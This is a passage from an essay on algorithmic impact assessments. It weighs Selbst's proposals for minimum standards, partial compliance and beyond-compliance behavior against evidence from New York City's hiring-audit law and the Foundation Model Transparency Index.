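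The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, shows what a floor might look like. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6, so the tool fails. To pass, it would have to select at least 40 of the women if the men's rate stayed the same. Anyone with the four numbers can check this, and a compliance officer can't reinterpret a failing ratio as a passing one.

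A firm can still pass without helping anyone. If the tool selected only 37 of the men, the ratio would rise to 0.81, but no more women would get through. If the tool picks people for interviews, the employer could interview ten more women and still hire the same people as before. The ratio also measures only one kind of harm. It wouldn't change if the tool used private data applicants hadn't agreed to share, or if it marked down every applicant with a stammer, provided stammering was equally common among the men and the women.

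Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms from impacts, which they define as measures that stand in for harms. An environmental study may measure the pollutants in a river, while the people living beside it suffer illness, ruined crops and the loss of somewhere pleasant to go. Harms depend on people's circumstances, whereas assessors standardize impacts so that different parties can discuss and act on them. They argue that, with algorithms, organizations risk settling on metrics that suit them but are "inappropriately distant from the harms experienced by people".

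Someone has to decide which harms an impact assessment covers. A firm left to decide alone will be tempted to pick harms that are easy to measure or expensive to itself, so Selbst argues that a statute or regulation should specify which harms count.

Metcalf and colleagues are warier of official lists than Selbst is. They say nobody can simply decree the right measures, because a prescribed process can also miss harms, and they want deliberation that includes several kinds of expertise and the affected communities. Selbst also wants those communities to have a say, and eventually some control. But he finds that existing proposals give too little detail on how to arrange this, since community groups often lack money and technical knowledge, and there is no good method for choosing who represents them. A sensible compromise would be a legal list that firms can't shorten, plus an open-ended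 question about what the list leaves out.

### Ignorance and cooperation

One objection to minimum standards is that AIAs exist because regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Selbst accepts that this makes fully prescriptive regulation unrealistic. He proposes that regulators set the goals and a minimum standard, and let firms work out how to meet them.

This works for the hiring tool because a regulator can require 0.8 without knowing whether the disparity comes from the data, the labels or the choice of what to predict.

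It works less well for the imaginary cancer test, where doctors miss 20% of cancers and the AI misses 15%. A cautious regulator with little information might forbid any AI that misses more than 10%. The hospital would then have to drop the tool and rely on its doctors, who miss more cancers. Basing the limit on the doctors' miss rate would avoid this, but somebody would have to measure that rate first.

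So the reply works where people can already measure the harm and defend a threshold. Elsewhere, the law can require a firm to investigate a particular harm but can't yet set a limit on it, so the firm regains some discretion.

Selbst concedes more to the other objection, that strict standards discourage cooperation. The more a law relies on concrete requirements and checks, the more firms will treat passing the checks as the goal and the regulator as an opponent. Bamberger and Mulligan similarly warn about strong central control. Selbst would consider it a serious loss if firms that might have exceeded the law stopped at the minimum. He would therefore keep the requirements minimal and have regulators cooperate with firms on everything beyond them, much as the legal scholar Jody Freeman proposes that an agency set a minimum and then negotiate how far beyond it to go.

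This limits the damage, but a floor could still hurt the knowledge goal, the part that Selbst says "really can make an AIA regime worthwhile". If a firm's tool fails with a score of 0.6, a frank account of how its developers got that result could become evidence against the firm, so its lawyers will want the account to be short.

Lawmakers could offer a safe harbor, which would protect firms from penalties for problems that they disclose and fix. Selbst warns that safe harbors can grant immunity too easily. A narrower version might protect the candid explanation but not the ratio, so the firm would still have to raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. But if the protection extended to private lawsuits, it would deprive rejected applicants of the explanation they need to sue.

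## Whether partial compliance is enough

Even with a floor and a safe harbor, some firms will file vague assessments and others will file none. Selbst thinks policymakers can learn anyway, because the knowledge goal "does not require full compliance to be successful".

Selbst starts by comparing AIAs with discrimination and privacy law. Those laws mainly protect individuals, so each firm that evades them is a failure of the law. An AIA doesn't enforce any particular person's rights. If one company does only a superficial assessment, its own product probably won't improve, and the goal of better design fails in that case. But Selbst expects companies that build similar systems to run into similar trouble and try similar fixes. Once enough of them have filed decent records, another record adds little, though he doesn't say how many are enough. Even a failed fix is useful if the firm documents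 it.

### When records repeat one another

An invented example shows how a few records might be enough. Suppose hiring tools fail in four ways: the developer picks a bad target, the data comes from the wrong people, the labels are biased, or employers misuse the scores. Suppose also that each record has a 50% chance of revealing any given type of failure, whatever the other records reveal. The chance that three records all miss a given type is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, so three records would reveal 87.5% of the types on average. Five would reveal about 97%. If a hundred firms make such tools, a regulator could learn about nearly all the types of failure from five firms' records.

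If bad targets occur only in firms that file nothing, three records reveal about 66% of the types on average, five reveal about 73%, and even five hundred reveal at most 75%. The regulator might not notice that anything was missing, because later records would mostly repeat earlier ones, as they would if there were nothing left to find.

It matters which firms comply, not just how many, because a firm that knows its tool is bad has more reason than most to keep quiet. This is an inference about AIAs, but Wright and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry in *Null Compliance* about New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software, where employers who control access to their own results may publish mostly the favorable ones.

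Copying causes a different problem. If five employers file the same analysis of the same vendor's tool, the regulator still has only a 50% chance of learning about any given type of failure, the same as if one had filed.

### Why some firms do more than they must

Selbst hopes that better firms will eventually lead reluctant ones to improve. He relies on research into beyond-compliance behavior, in which firms work toward public goals that the law doesn't require. His examples include pulp mills that paid to reduce foul smells, and Apple, which made apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them.

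Some of this is self-interest, since a firm may want a good reputation or a head start on a future rule. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, whose studies Selbst cites, argue that firms also need a "social license", roughly the public's tolerance of what they do. How far a firm goes depends on that pressure and on what it can afford. In trucking, they found little social pressure to pollute less where competition was fierce and no regulation applied. Companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to do extra.

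Like an obscure trucking firm, a hiring-software vendor seems less visible to the public than a pulp mill. People who live near a mill can smell it, but a rejected applicant may not know which company's software ranked them, let alone whether the ranking was unfair. Pressure on the vendor would probably have to come from the employers who buy its software.

Madaio and colleagues found that AI fairness work often depended on a few passionate advocates rather than a settled process. These advocates give a regulator allies inside firms, but a firm can lose them.

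To explain how one firm's good practice might reach others, Selbst uses institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in a field to grow alike. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three mechanisms in 1983:

- Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, such as a statute that makes every vendor file an AIA.
- Mimetic isomorphism is imitation. A vendor that doesn't know what a good assessment looks like copies one from a respected rival.
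- Normative isomorphism comes from shared training and professional standards. Engineers who learned to test for bias at one company expect to do it at the next.

None of these mechanisms requires the practice to be efficient or good. Lauren Edelman explains the spread of symbolic structures through the same kinds of copying, and Ari Waldman watched privacy professionals swap protocols at industry conferences. A vendor could copy a rival's candid account of the designs it rejected, but copying a template that omits rejected designs would be cheaper.

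Selbst replies that imitation among firms need not weaken compliance. If leading firms win customers or get on better with regulators because they do serious assessments, others have a reason to follow. He cites research by Denise Anthony and colleagues on health-care privacy, which found that imitation could lead to voluntary compliance. That supports the possibility, but a regulator would need to know what the leading firms are doing before encouraging others to copy them.

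Selbst admits that his hopes may be unwarranted and that it's hard to tell how common beyond-compliance behavior is. He also points to Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the work on responsible AI and helped develop "model cards", short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Google fired both within about three months, on what Selbst considers an arguably thin pretext, but kept using model cards. Evidently, a document format can spread, and stay in use after its designers are fired, without showing how committed a firm is to responsible AI.

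### Making cooperation the easier choice

Selbst doesn't expect enforcement alone to produce good assessments, so he looks for ways to make firms want to cooperate. One is the penalty default, an unattractive outcome that applies unless the firm does something to avoid it. In Karkkainen's example, the default is a costly full impact statement. Unlike a fine, a penalty default applies automatically, so no official has to accuse the firm of anything and the two sides can keep working together.

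The prospect of regulation can work the same way. When a new law seems likely, companies often write a code of conduct together. The legal scholar Kristelia García argues that even legal uncertainty can be a penalty default, because businesses will give something up to escape it.

By the arithmetic above, excusing firms with already accepted designs from a full AIA would sacrifice little knowledge, since their records would mostly repeat what others had filed. But the full AIA has to apply by default to firms that file nothing. If a firm can decide for itself that the law doesn't cover it, filing nothing is easier than completing even a short assessment.

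The other idea is to ask for information at the right moment. Madaio and colleagues ran workshops and interviews with practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They found that people are much more willing to use a checklist at "pause points", where stopping to fill it in is less of a burden. Researchers have found the same in aviation and medicine. Selbst expects developers to resist a rule that makes them stop and document every change, because they often finish a model through repeated tweaking and testing.

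The checklist could serve as a model for an AIA. Despite its name, it includes open-ended prompts, for example about a system's purpose, its possible misuses and the people it will affect. The practitioners wanted to adapt it to their own companies and teams, which fits Selbst's preference for flexible rules. He also suggests building on documents that engineers have already proposed for datasets, trained models and finished services, because these match the way developers divide their work.

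Reports written at pause points could still leave out some of what Selbst most wants to know. CarCorp, the company that sold car buyers' details to dealers, kept changing what it was trying to predict. A report due when the model was finished might mention only the last target. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to file the first report before training and to explain in each later report what had changed.

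### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 tests part of the argument. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. These audits are much narrower than AIAs. They report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and race, but don't have to explain the reasons for a tool's design. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. Employers' responses to it show which firms publish when they have room to avoid it, but not how much people would learn from a good AIA.

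Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies entirely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and the law might cover only one of them.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look up 391 employers as if they were searching for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or may have had results they didn't want to post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the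 law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level. But people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That could be a rational choice, since a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. They add that their data can't prove employers were hiding bad results.

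Later evidence suggests that, although there may be selection in what gets published, many unfavorable results still appear. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figures than it seems, because those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one.

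It is unclear how much anyone can learn from the audits. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different employers' reports with no explanation, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share underlying analyses. The rules let employers pool their data, so an employer's audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. Selbst expects records to repeat because separate firms run into the same problems, but these audits may repeat because firms are posting the same numbers.

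Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex, and the tool selected none of them. If they were all women, the true rate for women is 45 out of 150 and the ratio is 0.6. Using a worst-case assumption of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%. (Some audits didn't even use real applicants' scores. They used scores from a random number generator.)

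The city did little about any of this. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, summarized in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

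This matters for Selbst's argument because a record is useful only if somebody reads it properly. The 50% chance in the invented example depends on the regulator as well as the firm. If the Comptroller's count is right, the department caught about one problem in seventeen.

The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper. It also has more money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

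Better staff could read the published audits more carefully, but they would still struggle to find employers who have quietly decided that the law doesn't cover them. A penalty default could help. The city could presume that any employer using scoring software needs an audit unless the employer files a short, signed account of how it uses the scores. At present, an employer that says nothing faces no consequences unless somebody complains and the complaint reaches the city.

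### Do AI developers copy the most open firms?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index bears on Selbst's longer-term hope that good practice will spread. Its researchers score major AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models. Most of this disclosure is voluntary, so the index shows how far norms spread without an AIA law behind them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these results:

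| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 results seemed to support Selbst's analysis. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Some also set up internal processes to prepare the reports.

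Most of the gain had disappeared by 2025. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. They also had to gather the information for six companies themselves. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the top scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

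The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ended up in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. If this is isomorphism, the companies have converged at an average score below 40 out of 100. IBM, which scored 95, disclosed information on six indicators that no other company did. Others may yet copy it, but a high score at the top doesn't raise the other companies' scores within a year.

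The results also don't fit well with the trucking research, which suggests that companies with famous names should do the most. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy. That would be mildly encouraging for hiring software, which is also sold to businesses, provided that employers want to know about a tool's failures. It's hard to be sure they do after what happened in New York.
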